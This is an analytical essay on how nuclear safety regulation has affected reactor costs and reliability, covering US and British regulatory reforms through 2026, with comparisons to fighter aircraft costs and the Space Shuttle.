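The industry's average risk estimate has fallen about tenfold since the early 1990s, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute, but part of the fall came from changes in the models. To exclude these changes, the institute ran the NRC's current models of six reactor types with both older and recent failure data. The estimated risk fell by a factor of 2.7 to 6.8, averaging 4.3. For a large Westinghouse reactor, it fell from about 1 in 10,000 a year to 1 in 69,000. Events that could start an accident had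 become about a third as frequent, and equipment failed about half as often. The comparison leaves out new hardware and procedures, so it shows how much more reliably the plants ran but not what the added safeguards contributed.

No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but that record cannot confirm the risk estimates, because it would be likely under either the older or the newer ones. The country's reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since then. Over that time, they would have had a 79% chance of avoiding core damage at the older average risk for the six types, and a 95% chance at the newer average.

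Near-accidents are more frequent than accidents, so they provide a little more evidence. The NRC tracks *precursors*, which are events or faults that noticeably raise the chance of core damage. Their number fell between 2014 and 2023, but the more serious ones, which raised that chance to at least 1 in 10,000, showed no trend. These are so rare that an improvement would be hard to detect.

The NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in its top performance category for 2025, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. But the NRC set many of the thresholds for these ratings so that about 95% of reactors would have met them in the late 1990s. A high rating today mainly means that a plant is doing at least as well as most plants did then.

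### The same plants before and after the accident

The best study of the reforms after Three Mile Island is *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996). It followed 47 plants that had opened before 1976, so it could compare the same plants before and after the accident. Its data covered 5,349 periods of operation between 1976 and 1991, each ending in a planned or unplanned outage. The study used these data to estimate the risk that a running plant would have an unplanned outage. More than 70% of the unplanned outages began with an emergency shutdown. The estimates allowed for the time since the plant had last refuelled, the length of its previous outage and whether it was in its first year.

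On average, the risk was 20% lower in 1980–85 than in 1976–79, and 49% lower in 1986–91. Simple counts of outages per year make the early improvement look larger, because plants were out of service for more of the early 1980s and so had less running time in which to break down.

David and colleagues thought it plausible that the reforms had played a major role. Plants usually improve quickly when new and more slowly as they age, but these improved faster in their second decade, when the reforms were taking effect. By 1988 the industry had 71 full-scale control-room simulators, up from 12 in 1979, and in ten years it had increased its training staff eightfold. The plants with the worst records, where regulators had most reason to intervene, also improved the most. Twelve of the 15 plants with the highest risk before the accident improved significantly, compared with 3 of the 15 with the lowest.

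Some of the second pattern could be luck, since a plant that has had a few unusually bad years will tend to do better afterwards even if nothing changes. David and colleagues replied that if luck were the explanation, the best plants should also have done worse later, and they did not. A more serious weakness is that the study, like those of construction costs, has no comparison group of plants outside the new rules. Better equipment might have reduced outages without the reforms.

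Having few outages doesn't guarantee safety either. The plant with the lowest outage risk before the accident was the first reactor at Three Mile Island, which had the same valve flaw as its twin, the reactor that melted down.

### New owners, same rules

Around 2000, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies, which sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at these reactors with changes at those the utilities kept. The sold reactors later had fewer unplanned shutdowns, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

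Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had earlier found that the sales raised electricity output by 10 percentage points. The NRC regulated all the plants, so its requirements cannot explain why the sold ones did better. Hausman suggests that the new owners maintained their plants more carefully because an outage cost them profits, while a regulated utility could often recover its costs from customers. But this incentive depends partly on a regulator that is willing to close unsafe plants.

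*Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019) corrects several problems in the data and methods of this research and finds a much smaller effect of the sales on shutdowns. Without the years 2008 and 2009, the effect is no longer statistically significant. There is still no sign that the sales made reactors less safe, but it is uncertain whether they made them safer.

### Paying more to build and less to run

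Safety knowledge can raise the cost of building a plant and lower the cost of running it. A more reliable pump, for example, costs more but prevents outages. David and colleagues found that unplanned outages took up 125 fewer days a year in total at the 27 plants where outage risk fell significantly. This saved about $48 million a year in replacement electricity. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities created after the accident to monitor one another, had a budget of $44 million in the mid-1980s. The savings would have covered INPO's budget, but not the added expense of retrofits and extra training. At 19 other plants, losses from unplanned outages increased.

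Spread over 27 plants, 125 days is less than five days each, which adds only about 1.3 percentage points to the capacity factor. Fewer breakdowns can therefore explain only a small part of the rise from 64.5% to 93.4%. Shorter refuelling outages probably contributed much more, because their average length has fallen by about two-thirds since 1990. Safety requirements had helped to lengthen these outages. Later, more flexible rules let plants do more maintenance while running, so some of the gain came from changing the requirements rather than adding to them.

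Even the whole improvement in capacity factor would not have paid for the rise in construction costs. A rise from 64.5% to 93.4% gives 45% more electricity from the same plant, enough to offset a 45% increase in its construction cost. But the overnight cost of a typical American reactor roughly quadrupled between 1971 and the mid-1980s.

The older plants also became more reliable, even though their construction had not included those higher costs. Small, old reactors were especially common among those with the lowest outage risk, both before and after the accident. This suggests that the requirements for training, monitoring and maintenance at existing plants deserve the most credit. There is much less evidence that the more expensive construction rules made plants run better, although in France the reactors that ran better had cost more to build. Some of the construction rules also guard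 against earthquakes and other rare events that would not show up in outage figures.

### Cohen's case against the rules

The physicist Bernard Cohen argued in his 1990 book *The Nuclear Energy Option* that tighter regulation had quadrupled the real cost of a reactor and done little to improve safety. The chapter is available online as *Costs of Nuclear Power Plants* (2012). Cohen reported that people who designed and built reactors often said in private that the extra spending had achieved nothing. He himself accepted that each new measure probably reduced the particular danger it was meant for, but thought it hard to tell whether this outweighed the risk from added complexity, since extra pipes can break and extra wiring creates more chances for mistakes.

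Cohen also pointed out that regulators had considered the plants they licensed between 1967 and 1973 adequately safe. Later research eased some worries, for example by showing that emergency cooling worked better than expected. In his view, only the lessons of Three Mile Island gave a new technical reason to spend more, and they added just a few percent to the cost. But he overlooked what engineers had learned from the Browns Ferry fire.

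*Uranium Triangle* (2022) provides statistical evidence that the extra scrutiny had some safety benefit. Reactors that waited longer for their operating licences had fewer reportable safety events once running, even after allowing for many other differences. However, a longer review was not necessarily a stricter one, because reviews also took longer where state governments took a more active part. The result also does not show that the benefits were worth the cost.

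The study of the 47 older plants partly supports Cohen. These plants predated many of the expensive construction rules, but their outage risk fell by half, which suggests that much of the improvement was possible without quadrupling the cost of new reactors. However, the study also counts against any broader claim that regulation achieved little, because stricter oversight and better training probably helped reduce the risk.

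### Safeguards that cause accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the worry about complexity into a general theory in *Normal Accidents* (1984). The theory concerns systems with two properties. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily understand at the time. *Tight coupling* means that each step follows the last too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow argued that in a system with both, several small failures will eventually combine into an accident. He called such accidents "normal" because they result from the nature of the system, not because they are frequent.

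On this theory, a new safeguard may prevent one accident but make possible another that engineers have not foreseen. Managers can't easily solve the problem either. Tight coupling calls for central control and well-rehearsed procedures, while complexity calls for operators who are free to improvise, and Perrow thought an organisation could not have both.

The theory is difficult to test, partly because there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling. It also doesn't specify how often accidents should happen. An "inevitable" accident might happen once in fifty years or once in a million years, so decades without a meltdown do not refute it.

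The 1966 accident at Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit cooled by liquid sodium, seems to fit the theory very well. That October, a zirconium plate came loose at the bottom of the reactor vessel and blocked the flow of sodium to some of the fuel. Two of the 105 fuel assemblies partly melted. Radiation alarms went off, operators shut the reactor down by hand, and there was no abnormal release of radiation outside the plant.

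The NRC's official account includes that much, but not the plate's purpose. John Fuller's *We Almost Lost Detroit* (1975) and other accounts add that the designers had installed such plates late, as a precaution in case melted fuel fell to the bottom of the vessel. If so, a safeguard against the effects of a meltdown caused one. But the accident also had a more ordinary cause, since the plate could come loose. Fermi 1 shows that safeguards can cause accidents, but it doesn't show that they cause more accidents than they prevent.

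### Why a third pump may add little

Extra safeguards more often disappoint in another way, by failing together. Suppose a backup pump fails to start once in every hundred attempts. If failures were independent, two pumps would both fail once in 10,000 attempts and three would all fail once in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each pump's failures are common-cause failures that disable every pump, such as a flood in the room they share. The chance that all n pumps fail is then approximately

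0.001 + 0.009ⁿ

where 0.001 is the chance of a shared failure and 0.009 is each pump's chance of failing by itself.

| Number of pumps | Chance that all fail, if failures are independent | Chance that all fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00108 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.00100 |

The second pump removes 89% of the risk. The third adds 50% more equipment but removes only about 7% of the remaining risk. The risk cannot fall below 0.001, however many pumps the utility buys.

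In this example the third pump still helps slightly, because adding pumps doesn't make the flood more likely. But an extra device can do harm if the shared failure starts in the devices themselves. Suppose each pump has a 0.001 chance of exploding and destroying the others. The chance of losing all of them is then about 0.0021 with two pumps and 0.0030 with three, so the third makes the system 44% more likely to fail. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, points out that an additional aircraft engine can likewise keep a plane flying if another stops, but it could also explode.

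A pump of a different design is often a better investment than another identical one. One pump might run on electricity and the other on steam, in separate rooms. If this cut shared failures from a tenth of all failures to a hundredth, the probability of both pumps failing would be about 0.0002, which is 82% lower than with two identical pumps.

Independence is expensive, though, because a second design needs its own tests, spare parts, procedures and training, as well as the extra space and cable. If a utility divides its orders equally between two manufacturers, each also makes half as many pumps and gains less production experience. At a learning rate of 20%, each pump costs 25% more than if one manufacturer had made them all.

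Different designs can still fail at the same time. In a 1993 case described by the NRC, a plant lost an emergency diesel generator and a steam-driven pump together, while another generator was out of service for maintenance. Engineers can use operating records to estimate how often such failures happen. The NRC's risk models include estimates of common-cause failures, which Idaho National Laboratory updates every four or five years in *Reactor Operational Experience Results and Databases*. These failures are harder to estimate for digital controls. Liu, Ma and Lane point to limited operating experience, inconsistent classification of failures and poor modelling of how hardware and software depend on each other. Software is especially vulnerable to shared failures because every copy of a program contains the same mistakes.

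### Backup people

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) asked whether adding guards would make nuclear sites more secure. Besides common-cause failures, he identified two human problems that can make extra protection backfire. People may take less care when they expect somebody else to catch a problem, and an organisation that feels safer may take more risks.

A second check can easily lose its benefit if the inspectors rely on each other. Suppose an inspector working alone finds 90% of faults. Two equally careful inspectors working independently would miss only 1%. But if relying on each other means each finds only 65%, together they would miss 12%, slightly more than the 10% that one careful inspector would miss.

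Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, were more optimistic. Starting in the 1980s, they studied what they called *high-reliability organisations*, which ran complex, dangerous systems for long periods with few serious accidents. These included aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. The researchers credited constant training, openness about mistakes and overlapping responsibilities, with people actively checking one another's work. They also found that senior officers made the decisions in routine conditions, but when things moved fast, the people with the relevant knowledge took over, whatever their rank. This finding counters Perrow's argument that an organisation cannot be both centralised and decentralised.

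This research started with organisations that had good records, so it may have missed others that trained just as hard and still had accidents. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan examined the American nuclear weapons programme, which had never had an accidental nuclear explosion, and found a long list of near-accidents. In one of them, in January 1968, a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near an early-warning radar in Greenland. It had been circling there to guard against false alarms, so that its crew could confirm whether an attack had really destroyed the base. If one of the bombs had exploded and destroyed the radar, the flight could have caused a false alarm.

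The record of American reactors fits the optimists' view better, at least for ordinary breakdowns. The risk of an unplanned outage at the 47 older plants halved as retrofits accumulated, while their operators were getting much more training. If added complexity usually outweighed the benefit of new safeguards, that risk should have risen. The comparison cannot settle the question for the rare disasters that worried Perrow, because the United States has not had another meltdown.

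## Attempts to slow the rise in nuclear costs, 1985 to 2026

A regulator can cut the cost of a safety requirement by removing it, but this gives up whatever protection it provided. Builders can sometimes keep the protection by finding a cheaper way to meet the requirement. A single saving of either kind lowers the price of a reactor, but a reform changes the learning rate only if it slows the arrival of new requirements or helps builders learn faster.

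### Retrofits that had to justify their cost

The NRC tried to slow new requirements in 1985 by rewriting its backfit rule. Before ordering a retrofit, the agency now had to show that the retrofit would substantially increase the protection of the public, and by enough to justify its direct and indirect costs. The rule exempted changes needed to bring a plant into compliance with existing rules or to prevent undue risk. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 1987 because it left unclear whether the NRC could consider costs when setting the minimum level of safety required by law. Under the clearer version issued in 1988, the NRC cannot consider cost when it defines or ensures "adequate protection", the legal minimum.

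After the 2011 accident at Fukushima, the NRC used the rule's exception for adequate protection to order every American plant to prepare for a long loss of power, mostly with portable pumps and generators. It also considered requiring filters on the emergency vents of some older reactors, but dropped the idea in 2015 because the expected gain in safety was too small to justify the requirement under the rule.

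Its effect on construction costs is unknown, because no American utility started building a new reactor between the late 1970s and 2013. AEI now proposes a law that would allow changes during construction only after regulators find a substantial hazard. A law would be harder to undo than an NRC rule, but the threshold would not be entirely new. A hazard as serious as the one the Browns Ferry fire revealed would probably meet it.

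### Approving a design before building it

Under the older licensing system, a utility got a permit to build, often before the drawings were finished, and applied for permission to operate later. In 1989 the NRC added another route, in which a manufacturer could get approval for a complete standard design and a utility could then get a single licence to build and run a plant that used it. This was meant to settle most safety questions before construction began.

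Few companies built plants under this framework. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) cites a count of only two plants approved under it since 1989, which is too low because the NRC also licensed plants in Florida, Michigan, Texas and elsewhere that their owners then shelved. Getting a licence was not the main obstacle for those plants. Approving a design also does not ensure that anyone will order it repeatedly, as one South Korean utility did while that country's costs fell.

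A fixed design can also cause delays. In 2012 inspectors found that some reinforcing steel in the foundations at Vogtle did not match the approved design. The owners had to apply for a change to their licence, which delayed the work for months.

### The AP1000

Westinghouse designed the AP1000 to need less safety equipment. Its passive cooling system stores water in large tanks inside and above the containment building. In an accident, gravity and natural circulation move the water, which can keep the fuel cool for three days without outside power or operator action. Because cooling does not depend on diesel generators, the plant can use ordinary industrial ones. By Westinghouse's count, the AP1000 has about half as many safety-grade valves as an older plant of similar size, a third fewer pumps and 80% less safety-grade piping.

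Passive cooling therefore leaves a requirement in place but reduces the work needed to meet it. Some of that work shifted to the containment building, however, which became more expensive because the design needed a much thicker steel shell.

Westinghouse submitted its AP1000 design in 2002, and the NRC approved it in January 2006. In 2009 the NRC responded to the September 2001 attacks with a rule requiring designers of new reactors to show that a plant hit by a large airliner could still keep its fuel cool or its containment intact. The rule also applied to new plants using a design the NRC had already approved. Westinghouse replaced much of the outer concrete building with steel plates filled with concrete. NRC staff found the first version of the new structure inadequate, and the agency did not approve the revised design until December 2011, more than three years after the owners of Vogtle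 signed a construction contract.

This fits the argument that safety knowledge raises costs, but not the version in which that knowledge grows with the number of reactors built, because regulators learned of the danger from the attacks, not from experience with reactors. Early approval also has a limit, since a regulator can still reopen a finished design when a new danger appears.

The aircraft rule was only one reason for the AP1000's troubles. The four AP1000s that China began building in 2009 and 2010 used the older design for the outer building, but they still opened roughly four to five years late, partly because of faulty coolant pumps. Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy in March 2017, and four months later the owners of V.C. Summer in South Carolina abandoned two partly built AP1000s after spending about $9 billion.

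The owners of Vogtle finished their two reactors in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. AEI puts the total cost at about $35 billion, up from an original estimate of about $14 billion. The overnight cost was about $10,800 per kilowatt, or $24 billion for the pair, and most of the other $11 billion was financing.

A 2024 Department of Energy report, summarised by AEI, traced the overruns to four causes. For some components, between 40% and 80% failed their tests and needed rework. Factories delivered prefabricated modules late or incomplete, construction began before engineers had finished enough of the design, and the workforce had little experience after 30 years without new reactors. None of these is a new safety requirement, although strict nuclear standards probably contributed to the failed tests, and the redesigned building probably contributed to the unfinished engineering.

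The same report found that the second of the new reactors, Unit 4, cost less than Unit 3. The two had the same design, site and safety rules, so the saving probably came from production knowledge. If Unit 4 cost 20% less, for example, an average of $10,800 per kilowatt would mean $12,000 for Unit 3 and $9,600 for Unit 4. Part of the saving may have come from work that had to be done only once, such as correcting a drawing.

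AEI expects a programme of ten identical reactors to bring "far steeper unit-cost declines". At a learning rate of 20%, the tenth reactor would cost a little under half as much as the first. That rate is optimistic for reactors spread over several sites and companies, because earlier American savings depended heavily on the same firm building another reactor.

Flamanville 3 in France, an EPR that relies on extra backup systems instead of passive cooling, also went over budget. EDF started building it in 2007, expecting to spend €3.3 billion and finish in 2012. It connected the reactor to the grid in December 2024, at a construction cost of about €13.2 billion in 2015 euros, excluding interest.

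One of the delays came from an attempt to meet a safety requirement in a simpler, cheaper way. EDF promised main steam pipes of such high quality that the design could treat a break as practically impossible and omit some protection against one. The savings depended on the welders meeting that standard the first time, but inspectors found that many of the welds fell below it. In 2019 the French regulator required EDF to repair eight that were very hard to reach because they were inside the walls of the containment building.

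### American reforms since 2024

In 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which reduced licensing fees for developers of advanced reactors and offered them prizes. President Trump went much further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, which gave the NRC 18 months to decide on a reactor licence and required it to rewrite its regulations. Other orders signed the same day let the Energy and Defense departments authorise reactors on federal land without a direct role for the NRC, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. Joe Dominguez, head of Constellation, the country's largest nuclear operator, complained at the signing that companies were "answering silly questions, not the important ones".

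Some of the rules that followed make it cheaper to show that a reactor is safe. In October 2026 the NRC decided that companies applying for commercial licences could reuse test data from Energy and Defense department reactors. According to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*, applicants must still meet every safety requirement and explain how the commercial plant differs from the one tested. Opponents worried that classified data would escape independent scrutiny, but the NRC replied that it would still review each application itself.

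K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes an optional licensing route that the NRC approved in March 2026. A developer can propose its own safety measures and justify them with estimates of accident risk, instead of following detailed rules written for older water-cooled reactors. Congress had asked for this route in 2019, so the executive order was not the only reason for it.

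Other rules reduce outside scrutiny. New procedures for licence challenges set strict deadlines for hearings in cases announced from 3 December 2026. But according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the NRC withdrew a proposal that would have made opponents argue the merits of an objection before the NRC agreed to hear it.

In November 2026 the NRC also narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel that had called for stricter standards in 1965. From February 2027, unless the NRC receives significant objections, the committee will concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and will no longer routinely review licence renewals. The change is expected to save an average of about $390,000 a year, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). That is about a hundred-thousandth of what Vogtle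 cost, so the change matters much more for independent safety review than for the price of reactors.

No company has yet finished a commercial reactor under the new rules, so nobody can measure their effect on construction costs. Licensing may already be faster. The NRC took nearly four years to license Vogtle. In December 2025 its staff finished the safety review for the construction permit of TerraPower's Wyoming reactor after about 18 months, instead of the planned 27. But that review began a year before the executive order, and the company will also need an operating licence.

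Faster licensing saves less money than avoiding delays late in construction, because a company has spent relatively little before construction begins. If it has spent $500 million, waiting two more years at 7% interest costs about $72 million. At the same rate, a two-year delay near the end of a project like Vogtle, with $24 billion already spent, costs about $3.5 billion. A quick licence could even raise costs if it encourages a company to start building before the drawings are finished.

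### How low a radiation dose should be

The most heated dispute over the American reforms is about radiation. The NRC limits a worker's dose to 5 rem a year and a member of the public's to 0.1 rem. Even below those limits, operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). In July 2026 the NRC proposed keeping the main limits but replacing ALARA with a "graded approach", in which precautions would become stricter as a worker's dose got closer to the limit. The change could take effect in early 2027.

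ALARA depends on the *linear no-threshold model*, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to radiation dose, however small the dose. In his order, Trump called both flawed. The NRC still kept the model because it found no scientific basis for declaring any dose completely safe, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026).

In millisieverts, the American limits are 50 a year for workers and 1 a year for the public. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a report for the British government (Fingleton, 2025), puts the added lifetime chance of fatal cancer at about 0.005% per millisievert. Under the model, a year at the public limit therefore adds a risk of about 1 in 20,000, and a year at the worker limit about 1 in 400. The risk at the worker limit is high enough that keeping doses well below it matters a great deal.

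NRC Chairman Ho Nieh compares ALARA to a road with a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit and a second rule that people must drive "as slow as reasonably achievable". In Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026), Nieh says the uncertainty makes it hard to design reactors. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, replies that without ALARA companies would lose an incentive to keep up practices that protect workers and the public.

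The industry says that doses will stay low anyway. KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* reports that working in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive, since plants have to restrict access and take more measurements. This is a good reason to expect little change at existing plants, but a weaker one for new designs, where a company could save money by installing less shielding. Nieh also expects the main effect to be on new designs, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026).

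The NRC estimates that dropping ALARA and making the related changes would save industry about $9.5 million a year. Even if all the savings went to the country's roughly 95 reactors, each would save only about $100,000 a year. The case for the change therefore depends mostly on savings at future reactors, which are much harder to estimate.

Britain has a similar principle, and Fingleton found unusually clear evidence there of a ratchet, in which better safety performance leads to stricter requirements. In 2006 the nuclear regulator lowered its target radiation doses because plants had reduced the industry's average doses, though it acknowledged that estimates of the risk had not changed significantly.

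The British target for people living near a plant is 0.02 millisieverts a year. The regulator calculated it by dividing a yearly risk of death of one in a million, which official guidance treats as broadly acceptable, by the model's risk of 5% per sievert (1,000 millisieverts). An average person in Britain receives 2.7 millisieverts a year, mostly from natural sources and medicine, which is more than 100 times the target. The target is not a legal limit, but Fingleton found that companies and inspectors often treat it as a requirement.

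One result was expensive air filters added to the British version of a Japanese reactor design. They reduced the expected dose by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. Under the no-threshold model, that lowers a person's risk of fatal cancer by about 1 in 200 million for each year of exposure. Someone who accepts the model could still think the filters are a waste of money.

### Britain's reforms

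John Fingleton, an economist and former head of Britain's competition regulator, led the government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, which made 47 recommendations in November 2025. He called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and blamed regulators, government and industry.

Fingleton describes another ratchet in what British regulators call *relevant good practice*, or established ways to control a risk. Inspectors can come to expect the safety features of the latest plant in the next one, whether or not the risk has grown. During the review of the same Japanese design, inspectors objected to how high cranes would lift spent fuel. They cited a 30-centimetre limit from Sizewell B, a plant with a very different layout. One proposed solution was a 230-metre ramp. The regulator accepted the original design after considerable time and expense.

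Companies add some of the cost themselves. One told the taskforce that it had rejected factory-built modules partly because it thought the regulator would not like them, though they could have saved a lot of time and money. The regulator said that nobody had asked it. By contrast, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, argued for less elaborate earthquake protection at a new facility and saved about £94 million and nine months. These examples support Fingleton's diagnosis, but the taskforce kept much of its evidence confidential and did not estimate how much of Britain's high costs came from regulation, so it is hard to tell how typical they are.

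Repeating a reactor design can save money without reducing protection. At Hinkley Point C, an EPR plant under construction in Somerset, the first two emergency generators cost £38 million each and the next six £19 million each, according to the law firm Linklaters. The higher price mainly reflects one-off development and certification costs. Sizewell C will use the same design and will not need to repeat that work, so all its generators should come at the lower price. EDF forecasts that Sizewell C will cost 20% less overall than Hinkley Point C.

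The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) keeps the legal dose limits and the no-threshold model, but asks experts to define which risks are small enough to accept. The government also plans a commission to settle disagreements between regulators. In March 2026 it promised to carry out the reforms by the end of 2027, if Parliament passes the necessary laws.

The Centre for British Progress, a think tank, judged that only 10 of the 47 recommendations had progressed significantly by the end of September (reported in Wangmo, 2026, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*). Some of the promised definitions of acceptable risk were more than 90 days late. Regulators have published new guidance on writing shorter, clearer safety cases, and the government wants to cut the assessment of a new reactor design to two years. Neither has yet produced a measured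 saving in construction costs.

### Independence and expertise

Critics in Britain and the United States fear that regulators will find it harder to refuse a project the government wants. Britain plans to give its nuclear regulator a legal duty to support economic growth, climate goals and national security. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

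Support for reform does not always extend to the newer changes. Representative Diana DeGette, an original co-sponsor of the ADVANCE Act, says she strongly opposes any effort "to weaken standards in the name of speed", according to E&E News' *NRC considers eliminating half century old radiation standard* (2026). Reformers answer that needless delay also does harm, including more pollution from fossil fuels, and that clearer rules let inspectors concentrate on serious risks. Both concerns are reasonable, and which matters more will depend a great deal on the quality of the inspectors.

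The NRC has been losing experienced staff, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time jobs. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most senior people and that "they'll be replaced by interns and fellows", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. In Britain, Prospect, a union that represents nuclear regulators, complains that the government wants regulators to help growth but does not pay enough to attract and keep skilled people.

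These losses could raise costs as well as reduce safety. Fingleton found that a shortage of experienced people at both companies and regulators leads to overly cautious decisions. A new inspector may find it safer to ask for a 230-metre ramp that an experienced inspector could recognise as unnecessary.

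## Aircraft and spacecraft, 1945 to 2026: where safety raised cost and where both improved

The idea of the learning curve came from aircraft factories, but since the Second World War some aerospace costs have risen and others have fallen. Fighters have become far more expensive, while airline travel has become cheaper and much safer. Both kinds of aircraft have to meet demanding safety requirements, so comparing them helps to show when such requirements raise costs and when something else does.

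### Fighters and the price of performance

RAND's *Why Has the Cost of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Risen?* (2008) found that the costs of every type of American military aircraft, from trainers to bombers, had outpaced inflation for decades. Fighter costs rose 7.6% a year, according to a summary in the Norwegian defence study *Defence investment cost escalation* (Hove and Lillekvelland, 2015). Consumer prices rose 4.3% a year, so the real increase was about 3%. Patrol aircraft costs rose fastest, at 11.6% a year, largely because their main programme ran from 1974 to 1987, when inflation was high.

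RAND divided the causes into two groups. *Economy-driven* causes are the costs of labour, materials and equipment, which the armed services cannot control. *Customer-driven* causes include what the services ask for, how many aircraft they buy and government regulation. Between the F-15A of 1975 and the F-22A of 2005, economy-driven causes added about 3.5% a year, less than some measures of inflation. Nearly all of the real increase in cost between the two fighters must therefore have been customer-driven.

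The services mainly wanted better performance, especially stealth and lower weight. RAND also blamed regulation, but it meant rules that protect American industry and technology, the environment and workers' health, not rules about flight safety. Some of the added complexity must have made flying safer too, since a backup flight computer protects the pilot as well as the mission, but RAND did not estimate how much.

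The F-16 of the 1970s had 15 subsystems, and software managed 40% of its functions. The F-35 has 130, and software manages more than 90%, according to *Bigger Budgets = Fewer Planes* (2008), a news article about the RAND study. Meanwhile, workers became more productive. The two-factor model fits these changes well, except that most of the extra work came from performance demands rather than safety requirements. *Military Airframe Costs* (Younossi, Kennedy and Graser, 2001), an earlier RAND report, had warned that more complex airframes might cancel out the savings from new manufacturing methods.

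A fighter's cost usually falls while a factory keeps making the same version. When the air force orders an improved version, the cost jumps because the new radar or engine is more expensive and some of the workers' experience no longer applies. The cost then falls again from a higher starting point, but over several upgrades the rises can outweigh the falls. An F-15 cost $44 million in 1974 and $58.6 million in 2000, in constant dollars.

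A completely new aircraft brings a bigger jump in cost. *Augustine's Law* (Johnstone, 2022) compares 23 American fighters and attack aircraft by the estimated cost of the hundredth built of each type, which puts them all at the same point on the learning curve. It then estimates what a 30,000-pound aircraft would cost in each generation.

| Generation | Approximate period | Cost of the hundredth aircraft (millions of 2018 dollars) |
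|---|---|---|
| First | 1945–55 | 12.0 |
| Second | 1955–60 | 21.2 |
| Third | 1960–70 | 27.4 |
| Fourth | 1970–90 | 50.7 |
| "4.5" | 1990–2000 | 80.3 |
| Fifth | Since 2000 | 113.2 |

The average increase from one row to the next is 57%. At Wright's learning rate of 20%, two doublings of output would cancel that increase, so the 400th aircraft of a new generation would cost about as much as the 100th of the old one. But expensive aircraft sell in small numbers. The US Air Force stopped buying F-22s after 187 production aircraft, before output had doubled even once from 100.

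Without the adjustment for weight, the cost of the hundredth aircraft rose 6.6% a year in real terms. *The Dangerous Dive in Aircraft Production*, a 1986 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, put the rise at about 7% after adjusting for inflation and quantity. These rates are roughly double RAND's, probably because RAND's average includes years when the services kept buying existing types.

Norman Augustine, an aerospace executive and former defence official, made the trend famous with a joke. In 1979 he calculated that if fighter costs kept quadrupling every decade, the entire American defence budget would buy one aircraft in 2054, which the Air Force and Navy would have to share. The date is not a forecast, because his costs included inflation and he did not adjust for shrinking orders.

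Augustine also thought that cost correlated more closely with time than with speed, weight or other technical measures. But Johnstone found that for aircraft up to the fourth generation, a score combining payload, range, manoeuvrability and other abilities explained 85% of the variation in cost. Using international data, Hove and Lillekvelland found that fighter costs rose 7.0% a year in real terms, or 3.9% after adjusting for the number built and for characteristics such as weight and range. The remaining 3.9% could include the cost of stealth and electronics as well as safety.

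They argue that competition drives much of the rise, because a fighter is valuable only if it can beat the other side's. They calculated that record transfer fees for footballers had risen 6.7% a year in real terms, almost as fast as fighter costs. Footballers don't face growing safety requirements, so competition for the best can apparently raise prices this fast by itself.

### The Space Shuttle after two accidents

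Safety had a much clearer effect on the cost of the Space Shuttle, which NASA flew from 1981 to 2011. On 28 January 1986, a rubber seal in one of Challenger's booster rockets failed in cold weather, killing the seven astronauts aboard. NASA redesigned the joint with an extra seal and heaters, gave crews a limited means of escape, and stopped launching commercial satellites on the Shuttle. The Shuttle did not fly again for 32 months.

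On 1 February 2003, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, and another seven astronauts died. A piece of insulating foam had hit the wing during launch and made a hole in its heat shield. NASA removed the foam where the piece had come off and added a sensor boom so crews could inspect the heat shield in orbit. It also kept a second Shuttle ready for a rescue. This time the gap between flights was 30 months.

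| Period | Flights | Flights per year | Shuttles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1981 – January 1986 | 25 | 5.2 | 1 |
| September 1988 – February 2003 | 88 | 6.1 | 1 |
| July 2005 – July 2011 | 22 | 3.7 | 0 |

NASA flew nine shuttle missions in 1985 and planned to fly 24 a year by 1990, but it never flew more than eight a year after the Challenger accident. The plan was probably unrealistic anyway, and the shuttle flew slightly more missions a year on average between the Challenger and Columbia accidents than it had before Challenger.

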